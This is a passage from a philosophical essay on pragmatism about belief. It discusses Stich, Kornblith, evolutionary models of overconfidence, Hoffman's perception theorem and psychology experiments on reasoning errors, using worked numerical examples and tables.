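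Most of this work concerns actions and measures success by reproduction. De Lara also thinks of his payoffs as reproductive, but a pragmatist can use his calculation directly, because it would be the same if the payoffs stood for whatever the walker values. The walker would benefit from knowing that the chance is 5 percent, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer false beliefs, but the bites he could suffer while finding out might outweigh that benefit.

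### When overconfidence wins

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2011) describes a model in which false beliefs about oneself can replace accurate ones. Two individuals want a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the resource. Each claims it only if he thinks he is stronger. Everyone misjudges his rival's strength by e, and is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate it. Overconfident individuals also overestimate their own strength.

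If the value of the resource, r, is more than 1.5 times the cost of fighting, c, the only stable population is one in which everyone overrates their own strength by exactly e. If r is between a third of c and 1.5 times c, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals can always persist, but a population of accurate ones can persist only if e is small enough. If r is less than a third of c, everyone may become underconfident. Johnson and Fowler also simulated a more realistic version in which the size of the misjudgments varies. In that version, overconfidence wins when r is more than about 0.7 times c, underconfidence wins when r is less than that, and accuracy is stable only exactly at the threshold.

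The simpler version, with r = 2 and c = 1, shows why accurate beliefs do worse. The table shows what a person gets on average if he is equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker of the two.

| Difference in strength | Accurate person among accurate people | Accurate person among overconfident people | Overconfident person among overconfident people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than e | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
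| Between e and 2e | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| More than 2e | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An accurate person among overconfident people loses 0.375 in the closest contests, because he often fails to claim something he would have won. He gains 0.25 in less close contests by staying out of fights he would have lost. The closest contests are at least as common, so he does worse overall. But a population of accurate people does better than a population of overconfident people, because accurate people fight less. So someone choosing only for himself in an overconfident society should ask the Genie for overconfidence, while a society deciding how to educate all its children should prefer accuracy.

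False beliefs can also help a group at the expense of the person who holds them. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) models agents who come to misperceive the payoffs of their interactions. In less competitive environments, this leads them to cooperate. An agent who suddenly saw the real payoffs could do better in the short term by exploiting her neighbors, so whether her delusion serves her goals depends on whether she cares about them.

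In Johnson and Fowler's model, overconfidence is useful only because individuals never claim a resource unless they think they are stronger than their rival. Suppose a woman knows that she has a 30 percent chance of being stronger than her rival, who will claim the resource half the time regardless of his strength. If she claims it and he doesn't, she gets 2. If both claim it, they fight, which reduces her payoff by 1 whether or not she wins, so she can expect 0.3 × 2 − 1 = −0.4. Claiming gets her 0.8 on average and holding back gets her nothing, so she should claim the resource even though she is probably weaker. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge something close to this when they say that overconfidence makes individuals behave as if they had done such a calculation, with much less mental effort.

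Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, accept that biased beliefs can be optimal. But they argue that explanations based on overestimating one's chances in a conflict leave out something crucial, because we may also need to explain how the mechanisms behind our behavior came to be so constrained. The overconfidence model takes this constraint for granted. It measures the success of beliefs by reproduction, although Johnson and Fowler suggest that overconfidence could also spread among traders or firms that copy successful rivals. The payoff might then be money, which is closer to what people want.

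### Whether fitness beats truth

The psychologist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues think that, because of natural selection, we don't perceive the world as it really is. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where a file's icon is useful even though it looks nothing like what is on the hard drive. Their main mathematical argument is a theorem that Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017) prove in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*.

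The theorem compares two strategies for choosing between things that an organism senses. The "Truth" strategy finds the most probable state of the world behind each sensation, then picks the sensation whose most probable state has the higher payoff. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of every state that could have caused each sensation, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the sensation with the higher average. Both strategies use the same senses and the same information about payoffs and how common each state is.

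Prakash and colleagues give an example with three kinds of food. One food in seven is of kind A and is worth 20, three in seven are of kind B and worth 4, and three in seven are of kind C and worth 3. To make the sensations concrete, suppose that food always smells either sweet or sour. B smells sweet three times out of four, while A and C each smell sweet one time out of four.

| Smell | Chance of A (worth 20) | Chance of B (worth 4) | Chance of C (worth 3) | Expected worth |
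|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 5 |
| Sour | 3/15 | 3/15 | 9/15 | 6.6 |

The Truth strategy treats sweet food as B and sour food as C, so it chooses sweet food and gets 5 on average. The Fitness-only strategy chooses sour food and gets 6.6, because sour food has a better chance of being the very nourishing A.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that, across all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, the Fitness-only strategy will drive the Truth strategy to extinction with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of different sensations. That is 80 percent for 11 sensations and 98 percent for 101. This figure assumes that every pairing of the two strategies' top choices is equally likely. But both strategies use the same payoffs and probabilities, so we would expect their choices to match more often than this assumption implies. The payoffs real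 animals face are also not a random selection from all possible ones.

A bigger problem is that the winning strategy requires accurate beliefs about how likely each food is, given the smell. If the organism wrongly thought that A never smelled sour, it would expect only 3.25 from sour food and would choose sweet food, just as its rival does. The theorem shows that it is a mistake to act as though the most probable state were certain, as a householder does by going back to bed because there is probably no fire. It does not show that an organism would do better with false beliefs about the probabilities.

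Hoffman's group would reply that they do not think perception estimates the state of the objective world. In the published abstract of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, they state the result on the assumption that it does, and they take the theorem as a reason to reject that assumption. But the theorem applies only to organisms that settle on a single best estimate, not to those that keep track of several possibilities.

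They have a better argument that does not depend on the theorem. An organism with only a few possible sensations may do best if those sensations indicate what is good for it, regardless of the underlying quantities. Suppose a frog's eggs need water that is neither too fresh nor too salty. If the frog can have only two sensations, it does better with "good" and "bad" than with "fresh" and "salty," even though "bad" then covers both extremes. For a similar case with four sensations, Martínez calculates in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* that the best scheme that keeps quantities in their real order scores 0.48, while the best scheme of any kind scores 0.67.

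Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, object that the frog also needs to find food. If the larvae it eats live in fresh water, it has to tell fresh water from salty, which it can't do if both extremes produce the same sensation. They simulated populations of 1,000 agents that could see 11 quantities of a resource in only two colors. They counted an agent's perception as accurate if one color covered all the smaller quantities and the other all the larger ones. Each agent kept the same perceptual system for every task, but it knew which task it faced and could change its choices to suit it. After 1,500 generations, they recorded which kind of perception was most common.

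| Number of different tasks | Simulations in which accurate perception was most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Accuracy here means only telling large quantities from small ones, and it usually won only once there were a great many tasks. The result also depends on perception staying the same when an animal's goals change. Berke and colleagues think human vision works this way, citing visual illusions that persist after we know about them, but they acknowledge that psychologists still disagree about how far our goals affect what we see.

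Other critics reach similar conclusions with different arguments. Martínez, who cites Stich as one source of the view that evolution favors truth only when it is useful, finds that Hoffman's argument works only for agents that act on a single cue. An agent that has to combine information from several sources before it knows what is useful does best if its senses represent what is there and it decides what to do later. Angelucci and colleagues, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, find that partly accurate perception wins once the model allows the environment to change. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, cites an earlier argument that an animal with too little of something and an animal with too much of it need to do opposite things, so neither can work out what to do from a sensation that means only "bad".

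Dalla Riva also proves a more general result about perceptual systems that serve many tasks. The best system distinguishes any two states of the world that call for different responses in at least one task, as far as its number of sensations allows. It can merge all other states without loss. As an animal's tasks become more varied, it needs to make more distinctions. For a single task, the result reduces to Hoffman's.

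All of this work is about perception and measures success by reproduction, but the reasoning about multiple tasks should apply equally well to beliefs and personal goals. A person uses the same belief about a fire to decide whether to go outside and whether to turn on the sprinklers. If she has many goals, or does not know what she will want next year, she has a practical reason to want accurate beliefs about the things her decisions may depend on. This supports Lycan's guess more than Stich's, at least for people with varied goals, but it gives her no reason to care about distinctions that will never matter to any of her goals.

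### Positive illusions

Johnson and Fowler mention a 2009 review in which McKay and Daniel Dennett looked for false beliefs that might be biologically adaptive and found only one compelling candidate, positive illusions. The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown introduced this term in 1988, in a review of research on people who think too well of themselves, are too optimistic about their future, or think they have more control over events than they do. They argued that these illusions help people keep working toward goals they are unlikely to reach but would benefit from reaching.

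Haselton and Nettle describe several findings that fit this explanation. People overrate themselves, but not others, on desirable qualities. They think they are less likely than average to be in a car accident when they are driving, but not when they are passengers. In a meta-analysis of more than 70 studies from nine countries, Michael Hagerty found that people tend to think their own lives are getting better while life in their country is getting worse. These findings suggest that people are especially optimistic about things they can influence, but they do not show that the optimism benefits them.

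It is also hard to tell who has an illusion. If eight out of ten drivers say they are better than the median driver, at least three of them must be wrong, but we can't tell from the survey which ones. If the eight are happier than the other two, this may be because some of them really are good drivers and have fewer accidents. To show that the illusion itself makes people happier, researchers need an independent measure of how well each person drives and a way to rule out that happy people simply rate themselves higher.

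Some experiments avoid the first problem because the experimenter controls the outcome and knows that the participants have no control over it. Helena Matute gave people a task in which nothing they did made any difference. They developed superstitious routines and a strong feeling of control rather than giving up. They lost this feeling and became passive only after explicit feedback that the routines were useless. In other experiments, depressed people were less prone to the illusion of control than people who were not depressed. Haselton and Nettle conclude that such illusions are "healthy responses to an uncertain world." They may be right, but it could also be that depression removes the illusion, in which case teaching people to overestimate their control would not protect them from depression.

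The study most relevant to people's own goals is Taylor and colleagues' 1992 study of men with HIV who were beginning to develop symptoms of AIDS. Haselton and Nettle report that these men had unrealistic beliefs about how far they could control the disease, and that these beliefs motivated them to look after their health. Most people in their position want to live longer, so a belief that helped them do so would serve their own goals. But looking after their health may not have helped them live longer, and men who already took good care of themselves may have felt more in control as a result.

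Even if the beliefs did motivate them, an accurate belief could have justified the same behavior. Suppose a sick man would gain 50 times as much from slowing his disease as he would lose by exercising daily. He should exercise if the chance that it will slow the disease is more than 2 percent. If he correctly thinks the chance is 5 percent, he has a good enough reason to exercise without any illusion. The illusion helps only if a 5 percent chance would not motivate him, which is possible for someone who is ill and frightened. It could also mislead him about other things, such as whether he needs to make a will.

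Which illusions people have may depend on where they live. Some researchers have found that Japanese and Chinese people tend to criticize themselves instead of overrating themselves. Constantine Sedikides and colleagues found that Americans rated themselves highly on traits such as being self-reliant and unique, while Japanese people did so on traits such as being cooperative and respectful. Haselton and Nettle would expect this if each society rewards different traits. It would also fit Stich's pluralism, since a belief that helps people in one society might harm them in another. But social rewards are not always what a person wants. A student who overrates her chances of becoming a doctor may enjoy her years of study more as a result and then fail to qualify, when a more accurate view would have led her to a career she could have had. Whether the illusion served her depends on how much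 she wanted each of these things, which a questionnaire about her happiness doesn't measure.

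## How to compare two ways of reasoning by their results

To find out whether the student's optimism about becoming a doctor served her, we have to weigh her happy years of study against the career she missed, and ask what a more sober outlook would have brought her. Stich thinks we should judge every way of reasoning by a comparison like this. Reisner calls Stich's book the classic source for modern pragmatism about belief, and notes that Rinard defended a similar view in 2017.

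People want some things much more than others, so we need to consider how much each result matters as well as how probable it is. That gives a five-step procedure.

1. Say whose goals count.
2. List the ways of reasoning that the people concerned could actually use.
3. Estimate what each of them would lead to, and how probable each result is.
4. Multiply the value of each result by its probability.
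5. Add up the products for each way of reasoning and compare the totals.

The goals are usually the reasoner's own, but in a passage of *The Fragmentation of Reason* that Labinaz quotes, Stich refers to "the person whose interests are relevant to the purposes of the evaluation." When a hospital asks how its doctors should interpret test results, for example, the patients' interests matter more than the doctors'. In his 1991 reply to critics, Stich wrote that when he thinks about how to educate children or reform institutions, he wants to know which decision is most likely to lead to what *he* finds intrinsically valuable. A father choosing a school for his daughter might get one answer if he consults his own values and another if he consults hers. He has to decide whose values to use before he compares the schools, because the comparison cannot settle that.

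### Three ways of judging strangers

Suppose Rosa often has to decide whether to trust someone she has just met. A correct decision is worth s units to her, and a wrong one is worth nothing. If she is careful, checking what people tell her and asking others about them, she will be right 90 percent of the time, but the time and worry will subtract 2 units per decision. If she is quick and goes by her first impression, she will be right 80 percent of the time, with nothing subtracted. If she is hopeful and thinks well of everyone unless there is an obvious warning sign, she will be right only 75 percent of the time, but she will enjoy living among people she thinks well of, which adds 3 units per decision.

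| Strategy | Expected total | If s = 10 | If s = 30 | If s = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9s − 2 | 7 | 25 | 43 |
| Quick | 0.8s | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| Hopeful | 0.75s + 3 | 10.5 | 25.5 | 40.5 |

Rosa mostly lends people books and garden tools, so a correct decision is worth only 10 to her. She should be hopeful, even though this strategy makes the most mistakes. Her neighbor David lends people money, so a correct decision is worth 50 to him, and he should be careful. The two strategies are equally good when a correct decision is worth 33⅓. Being careful yields 15 more correct decisions in every 100, which are then worth 5 units per decision, and this equals the combined advantage of being hopeful in effort and contentment. The quick strategy is never the best of the three, but if Rosa could not manage to be hopeful, it would be her best choice, because it is better than being careful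 whenever a correct decision is worth less than 20.

Someone who values truth for its own sake can use the same procedure. If Rosa attached an extra value of 24 to each correct judgment, whatever she was lending, being careful would bring her 28.6 and being hopeful 28.5. This helps answer an objection Miriam Solomon (1994) raised in her review of the book in *Informal Logic*. She thought Stich was inconsistent to attack truth while allowing scientists to have "discovering and coming to accept important truths of nature" as a goal. But Stich's prediction was only about *most* people. If some scientists still value truth for its own sake, his procedure has to count that value.

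Most people make both small and large decisions. If half of Rosa's decisions were worth 10 and half were worth 50, she would average 25 by always being careful and 25.5 by always being hopeful. She would average 26.75 by being hopeful about books and careful about money, but she would have to notice which kind of decision she faced and change her attitude to suit it. If doing so lowered her average by more than 1.25, she would do better to be hopeful all the time. Judging a strategy without considering how it fits into the rest of a person's cognitive system can therefore be misleading.

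Solomon also doubted that people pursue happiness any better than they pursue truth, because they make mistakes about what will make them happy. Rosa may well misjudge how much she would enjoy being hopeful. But at s = 10, being hopeful beats being quick as long as the enjoyment is worth more than half a unit, so even a poor estimate would give her the right answer. David's choice depends more on the estimate, because he should stay careful if being hopeful would be worth 3 units to him but not if it would be worth 6. Rough estimates are good enough when one total is far ahead of the others, and when two totals are close, the person loses little by choosing the wrong one, provided the estimates are not far out.

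### What people could actually do

Imagine a fourth strategy that costs nothing and is right 99 percent of the time. It would bring David 49.5 instead of 43. But if no human being can read strangers that well, David isn't reasoning badly by failing to do so. As Labinaz reports, Stich thinks we should criticize a way of reasoning only if there is an alternative that "is both pragmatically superior and feasible." A feasible alternative is a way of reasoning that the people in question could in fact use, given their limits. (The fourth strategy would not help Rosa even if she could use it, because at s = 10 it would bring her only 9.9.)

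Samuels, Stich and Faucher (2004), in *Reason and Rationality*, defend this restriction with the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that we are not obliged to do what we cannot do. They apply it to the demand that all our beliefs be consistent, which the philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued is far too hard for us. The most straightforward test is to check every combination of truth and falsity for one that makes all the beliefs true. Beliefs built out of 100 simple statements have 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. A computer that checked a trillion of them every second would need 40 billion years, so the principle implies that we are not obliged to complete this test.

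People with limited time may do best with very simple rules. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues studied a rule for cases where a person recognizes only one of two things, such as two foreign cities. She guesses that the one she recognizes ranks higher on whatever she is asked about, such as population. Samuels, Stich and Faucher report that rules of this kind sometimes do better than statistical methods that take much more work. They also reject an argument that decision theory must set the standard because it would satisfy our desires best in the long run, citing John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead.

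Which strategies count as feasible depends on why we are asking. Stich, borrowing a phrase from the pragmatist William James, tells us to look for the "cash value" of the question, meaning what we would do differently if we had the answer. A teacher planning a year-long course can consider any strategy her students could learn in that time, while a doctor treating a patient can consider only the ones she already knows. *Rationality wars epistemological boundaries and the limits of reductionism* notes that disputes about how to define rationality also affect public policy. To decide whether to teach people statistics or redesign the forms people fill in, officials need to know which strategies those people could learn, rather than how a perfect statistician would read the forms.

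Michael Bishop accepts Stich's arguments about truth but thinks we may have overlooked one of our limits: "We tend to value truth, even when, from a pragmatic perspective, we shouldn't." If he is right, Rosa may be unable to keep thinking well of people once she knows that her hopefulness makes her wrong more often. Bishop thinks an account of good reasoning should allow for this, and might do so by putting truth at its center after all. Stich replies that Bishop offers no evidence that the attraction to truth is so strong, or that it would survive if people accepted Stich's account of what truth is.

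Bishop's suggestion is plausible for single beliefs, since few people could make themselves believe that a particular borrower is honest while looking at proof that he is not. But Rosa's strategy only requires her not to go looking for such proof, which many people manage easily. Psychologists could study whether she could keep this up after several disappointments. Until they do, we don't know whether being hopeful belongs on her list.

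### When an experiment shows bad reasoning

Psychologists who study reasoning errors usually assume what Samuels and Stich (2015), in *Irrationality*, call the Standard Picture. On this view, being rational means following rules from logic, probability theory and decision theory, so anyone who breaks one has reasoned badly. Samuels, Stich and Faucher object that, on this view, we would be irrational to use another feasible method even if it got us more of what we want.

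A pragmatist needs to know much more before criticizing anyone. The experimenter has to show that the participants understood the question and that they could have reasoned in another way that would tend to get them more of what they want. One of the experiments that Samuels and Stich describe comes close to meeting these conditions. Researchers asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if one person in 1,000 has the disease and the test gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. If the test detects every case, about one sick person and 50 healthy people in every 1,000 will test positive, so the answer is 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. Only 18 percent of participants gave an answer close to this, and 45 percent said 95 percent.

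Suppose a treatment does 10 units of good to a sick patient and 1 unit of harm to a healthy one. A doctor should give it only if the chance of disease is above 1 in 11. A doctor who mistakenly believes the chance is 95 percent will treat all 51 people who tested positive, doing 10 units of good to the one who is sick and 50 units of harm to the rest. A doctor who knows the chance is 2 percent will treat none of them, leaving her patients 40 units better off. If the treatment did 100 units of good to a sick patient, both doctors would treat everyone who tested positive, and rightly so, so the mistake would make no difference.

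The harm also depends on which patients the doctor sees. Suppose half the people tested at her clinic are sick. Out of 1,000 people, the 500 sick ones will test positive, and so will 25 of the 500 healthy ones. A patient who tests positive then has a 500 in 525 chance of being sick, or about 95 percent, so the habit that does so badly when a doctor screens the general public gives almost exactly the right answer here.

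We could judge a way of reasoning in many different sets of situations, and Samuels, Stich and Faucher regard choosing among them as a serious difficulty. We might use the situations our ancestors faced, everyday situations outside the laboratory, or only those of people with a certain amount of schooling. They are not sure there is a principled way to choose. For a pragmatist, though, the purpose of the evaluation largely determines which situations to use. If we want to know how a doctor should interpret tests, we should look at the patients she is likely to see. What worked for her ancestors matters only as far as it helps predict what will work for her.

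There is also some evidence that people could do better. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby stated the medical problem in numbers of people instead of percentages, 76 percent of their participants got it right. The change in format may not explain the whole difference, because their version also said that the test detects every case, which the original left out, and their participants were different people. Still, converting percentages into numbers of people takes only a minute, and most medical students could probably learn to do it. If they are going to screen the public, we have good grounds for saying that those who answered 95 percent were reasoning worse than they could have.

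The Linda experiment is a harder case. Samuels, Stich and Faucher say that following the conjunction rule there is clearly possible. That is true, but it shows only that people could have answered one question better. To show that they should change how they think, we need a feasible habit that would serve them better across all the situations in which they now judge by resemblance. We also can't assume that what some people can do is feasible for everyone. Keith Stanovich found that people who give the textbook answers to such problems tend to have higher scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test. For other people, reaching those answers might take more effort than the answers are worth to them.

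Experimenters can also be wrong about what people want. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a stranger part of a sum such as $10, and the stranger can accept the offer or reject it and leave them both with nothing. They play once and never learn each other's identity. A person who wanted only money would accept $1, but people frequently reject offers of less than a quarter of the total. Samuels and Stich report the reply that many people also value fairness. Someone who would rather turn down an unfair offer than have $2 is not making a mistake by rejecting it.

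In a related game, four players each get $10 and can put any part of it into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund by 50% and divides it equally. For each dollar a player contributes, she gets back 37.5 cents, a loss of 62.5 cents, and the other three get $1.125 between them. Contributing is a mistake if she cares only about her own money, but not if giving the others a dollar is worth more than about 56 cents to her.

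This way of defending people can go too far. In some societies, players of this game paid to punish those who had contributed *more* than average, which Samuels and Stich say appears to be "blatantly irrational." We could make these choices sensible by supposing that the punishers enjoy humbling generous people, but if our only evidence for this goal is the punishment itself, we could defend any choice this way. We need other evidence, such as whether the punishers regret what they did when they see the result, or whether they pay to humble generous people outside the laboratory.

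Some inconsistencies may do no harm. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose a program against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Most chose a program that would save 200 for certain over one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When other people read that 400 would die under the certain program, most chose the gamble, although the programs were the same. On the Standard Picture, an official whose choice would switch with the wording is irrational. But each program saves 200 people on average, so if the official wants only to save as many as possible on average, the wording does no harm here. It would do harm if it led him to choose a worse program, or if somebody with other aims chose the wording. A pragmatist has to find out how often such harm occurs.

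### Different verdicts from the same method

Stich's account is a form of relativism because it implies that Rosa and David should reason differently about strangers. Here the difference comes from what is at stake for each of them, but it could also come from their situations or abilities. Solomon points out that Stich is not saying that societies construct rationality. What a society thinks of David's carefulness affects the verdict only if it affects what he gains by being careful.

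In *Without Good Reason*, Stein argues that whether human beings are rational is an empirical question, a conclusion Stich could welcome. But Stein also describes a relativist picture in which "what counts as rational is indexed to each human being" (quoted in Labinaz). The worry is that nobody could then tell good reasoning from bad, and any way of reasoning would be acceptable.

Labinaz is right that this is too extreme. If David believes that being hopeful suits him best, he is wrong, and he loses 2.5 units each time he acts on that belief. Some strategies are also bad for both neighbors. A strategy that takes 2 units to use and is right only 70 percent of the time does worse than a quick first impression whatever the stakes, unless it has some other benefit. Stich has to accept that we could invent a person for whom it would be the best strategy, such as someone who loves being wrong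 about people, but this gives Rosa and David no reason to use it.

Bishop makes nearly the opposite observation, that Stich is a pluralist about many things but "a methodological monist" about evaluation, because he always asks what is most likely to bring about the things a person intrinsically values. Maria Baghramian likewise suggests that Stich may not be a radical relativist, since he applies one criterion to everybody. They are right, but Stich is not being inconsistent. He is a relativist about which way of reasoning is best, but not about how to find out, just as a shoe shop can use the same test of fit for every customer and still sell them different sizes.

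Stich's single method puts him in disagreement with some people about what makes reasoning good. A monk might think that everyone should reason as scripture directs, whatever the results. If he values this obedience for its own sake, Stich can count it among the monk's goals and may well advise him to carry on. That would not satisfy the monk, because he thinks his neighbors should reason the same way even if they do not value obedience, and Stich's method does not support that claim.

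Labinaz raises a different objection, that the approach is "very unstable." The criterion applies to everyone, but it doesn't determine which goals are worth having, and if several people face the same problem with different goals, he does not see how we could decide which strategy is best. Part of the answer is that his question doesn't specify for whom the strategy should be best. We can say which strategy is best for Rosa and which is best for David, just as we can say which shoe fits each of them. There need not be a further fact about which strategy is best independently of any particular person.

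The objection is stronger when people have to share a strategy. Suppose Rosa and David start a business together and need one policy about whom to trust, and the table still describes what each of them would get from it.

| Shared policy | Rosa | David | Sum | Sum if David's units count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Quick | 8 | 40 | 48 | 88 |
| Hopeful | 10.5 | 40.5 | 51 | 91.5 |

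If we add their totals, they should be hopeful. If a unit of David's counts for twice as much as one of Rosa's, they should be careful. The five steps don't include a way to compare what Rosa gains with what David loses, or to decide whether adding is fair. This gap matters because schools, courts and sciences need shared ways of reasoning. Solomon similarly complains that Stich does not discuss which goals are appropriate, although people argue about the proper aims of science and philosophers could help them. A reliabilist avoids the problem by giving everyone the same goal, which makes the comparison easier but doesn't show Rosa why she should accept the result.

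### Conflicting goals and bad ones

One person's goals can conflict too. Solomon quotes Stich's admission that it is "no easy task" to compare the things people value for their own sake. David might be unable to say whether thinking well of people is worth 3 units to him or 6. He can still calculate that, at s = 50, he should be hopeful only if it is worth more than 5.5 units. If he cannot say whether it is, he cannot use the procedure to choose a strategy, though he can still use it to conclude that being quick is worse than being careful.

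His goals may also change because of how he reasons. After 20 years of checking up on everyone, David might no longer care about having friends. By his new standards, he has lost nothing by being careful, but the younger David would have been appalled. Stich thinks few of us would let his Genie change our desires to suit the world, which suggests that we should judge by the goals David has when he chooses. But people in their twenties are often poor judges of what they will want at 50, and they can keep the same strategy for life. Stich's procedure needs a rule for choosing between earlier and later goals, because "what the person values" could mean either.

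Bad goals raise a moral problem. On Stich's view, if a swindler wants to cheat pensioners, the best way for him to reason is whichever way best helps him cheat them. Reliabilists face a similar difficulty, since they would have to admit that a swindler who judges his victims accurately is good at judging people. But suppose the swindler feels some guilt, and gets rid of it by persuading himself that pensioners are greedy and deserve to lose their money. If he cheats just as well and sleeps better, then by Stich's procedure his reasoning has improved. A reliabilist can say it has become worse, because he now believes something false about his victims.

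Stich can reply that it is an improvement only for the swindler. The rest of us can use our own goals when we decide what to teach people or which excuses to tolerate, and those goals are enough for us to decide how to treat him. But this reply also means that a pragmatist can say someone reasons well without praising that person or giving anyone else a reason to want them to continue.

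## Whether judging by results depends on truth after all

The swindler can succeed even if he is wrong about what pensioners deserve, but he has to be right about which of them have money and when their children visit. Whatever he wants, he has to know what his actions will lead to. *Epistemic Normativity* (Kornblith, 1993) uses this point against Stich, arguing that anyone who values anything has a reason to want a mind that gets at the truth. A pragmatist who follows his own advice should therefore judge minds by how well they do that.

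### Choosing a toaster

Kornblith agrees with Stich that we cannot learn why justified beliefs are worth having from the meaning of the word "justified," and he too looks for the answer in what people want. On this approach, rules about belief are hypothetical imperatives, which apply to a person only on some condition. "Take the 8:15," for example, applies only to people who want to be in town by nine. The philosopher W. V. Quine had something like this in mind when he described the part of epistemology concerned with giving advice as "the technology of truth-seeking." But that technology interests only people who seek truth, and Kornblith doubts that everyone shares any particular goal, because people are so diverse and "some of us are quite strange." He therefore wants a rule that applies to anyone who has goals, whatever they are.

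Kornblith's example is a choice between two toasters. To use the expected-value procedure, a buyer has to work out what would happen if she bought each one, decide how much she values those results, and do some arithmetic. If a $20 toaster breaks every two years and a $60 one lasts for ten, the cheap kind costs her $100 over ten years, so she should buy the $60 one. But if her mind favors happiness instead of truth, Kornblith thinks she will believe whatever it makes her happiest to believe about the toasters, her own values and the sum. She may decide that the $20 toaster will last forever, and waste $40. A mind that is supposed to make her happy then leaves her unable to find out which toaster would make her happier.

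Unlike Loewer's proof, which dealt with one decision at a time, this argument is about the mind that has to make all of them. The argument doesn't imply that truth is valuable for its own sake. Kornblith says he would welcome an argument for that but cannot see how it would go. He also doesn't think truth is all that matters in a mind, since a mind that always identified the best toaster but took a year to do it would be of little use.

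### Bad purchases count too

Kornblith's conclusion doesn't follow as easily as he suggests, because Stich's procedure counts ending up with a bad toaster among the results. A mind that makes people happy is different from one that believes whatever is pleasant.

| Kind of mind | Good choices | Value of the choices | Value of pleasant beliefs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate about everything | 90 | 180 | 0 | 180 |
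| Believes whatever is pleasant | 60 | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Accurate about most things, pleasant about a few | 88 | 176 | 25 | 201 |

The second mind is the one Kornblith describes, and Stich's procedure ranks it last. If its pleasant beliefs were worth 70 to her, it would rank above the first mind, but then she really would be happier with it, even though she would still buy bad toasters. The third mind ranks first. It might belong to someone who reads the guarantee before she buys a toaster but overrates her own singing.

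Kornblith thinks it fair to assume that the minds Stich recommends have mostly untrue beliefs, because it would be miraculous if minds suited to different purposes all produced much the same beliefs. Perhaps it would, but the third mind differs from the first without being wrong about most things. *The normativity of truth in cognitive evaluation*, a University of Tartu essay that defends Stich, reads Kornblith as claiming that truth is always useful for getting what we want. If "always" covers every belief, the singer is a counterexample. But the toaster argument needs only the weaker claim that nobody can get by without many true beliefs, and the singer has many.

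Stich's later description of his view fits the third mind much better than the second. In his 2009 replies, Stich says that most of the true* beliefs he is talking about are also true, and that the exceptions serve us better than the truth would. Solomon had already pointed out that Stich's argument shows only that an occasional true sentence might count as false*, not that the true sentences and the true* ones could be wholly different.

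Suppose a woman could have beliefs on 1,000 subjects. On 980 of them, the true* belief is also true. On the other 20, it is false but more useful than the true belief. If she had all the true* beliefs, she would rarely buy the wrong toaster, and Kornblith's argument would give her no reason to want a different mind. The 20 false beliefs could still affect many of her decisions. If each decision drew on ten of her beliefs at random, about 18 percent of decisions would involve at least one false belief. But Stich's description already allows for this, because a false belief is more useful than the truth only if it still helps her after we count the bad decisions it leads to.

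She would have trouble getting this mind without a Genie. Suppose she gains 5 from a useful falsehood and loses 3 from a useless one. Swapping a true belief for a false one is then worthwhile only if the false one has more than a 3/8 chance of being useful. If she picks subjects at random, the chance is 2 percent, and she loses an average of 2.84 per swap. To do better, she needs true beliefs, or at least accurate probabilities, about which falsehoods are useful, just as Harry needed to know about the crash.

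Kornblith admits that Stich would question whether the toaster buyer needs *true* beliefs, and says it would be interesting to see the calculation redone in Stich's terms. But reinterpreting her beliefs would not change what she buys, just as reinterpreting the farmer's beliefs would not change the harvest. *Relativism-pragmatism and the goals of cognition* holds that it makes no practical difference which kind of truth speakers of a language use. The rivals to truth that matter here are those that would change what the buyer does.

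Kornblith could fairly say that Stich has retreated. He says it would "rob Stich's position of its interest" if people who reason usefully turned out to have much the same beliefs as people who reason accurately. For most purposes, a school that trained students to reason usefully would then teach the same lessons as one that trained them to reason accurately. The schools would still differ on a few important cases, such as whether to correct a sick man's hopes, where the pragmatist would ask how the correction would affect him.

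### Using a mind to judge itself

People who compare ways of reasoning have to do it with the minds they already have. If their reasoning is bad, their opinion of it may be bad too. This looks circular, and Stich gave the problem its own section in the last chapter of *The Fragmentation of Reason*.

Reliabilists are in a similar position. A man who wants to check his eyesight can walk up to a distant object and touch it, but then he relies on his sense of touch and his memory of what he thought he saw. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines an argument as epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source. It reports William Alston's view that only such arguments can show that our most basic sources, such as perception, memory and reasoning, are reliable. Sosa similarly says, in a passage Stich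 quotes with approval, that nobody can check such sources "without eventual self-dependence." If this kind of circularity ruled out pragmatism, it would also rule out reliabilism.

The circle also doesn't guarantee that people will approve of their own ways of reasoning. A gambler who trusts his hunches can keep a record of his bets for a year, add it up and find that the hunches have cost him $3,000. He has used his memory and arithmetic to find fault with another part of his mind. Some methods could never fail a test of this kind, such as consulting a horoscope about whether to trust horoscopes. But reliabilists and pragmatists both have reason to want a better test than that.

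Someone who switches to a more reliable mind will be better at judging minds afterwards, while someone who switches to a more useful but less accurate one may be worse at it. Kornblith argues in a note that a person who had followed Stich's advice once could not follow it again, because she would be as bad at assessing her own mind as she was at assessing toasters.

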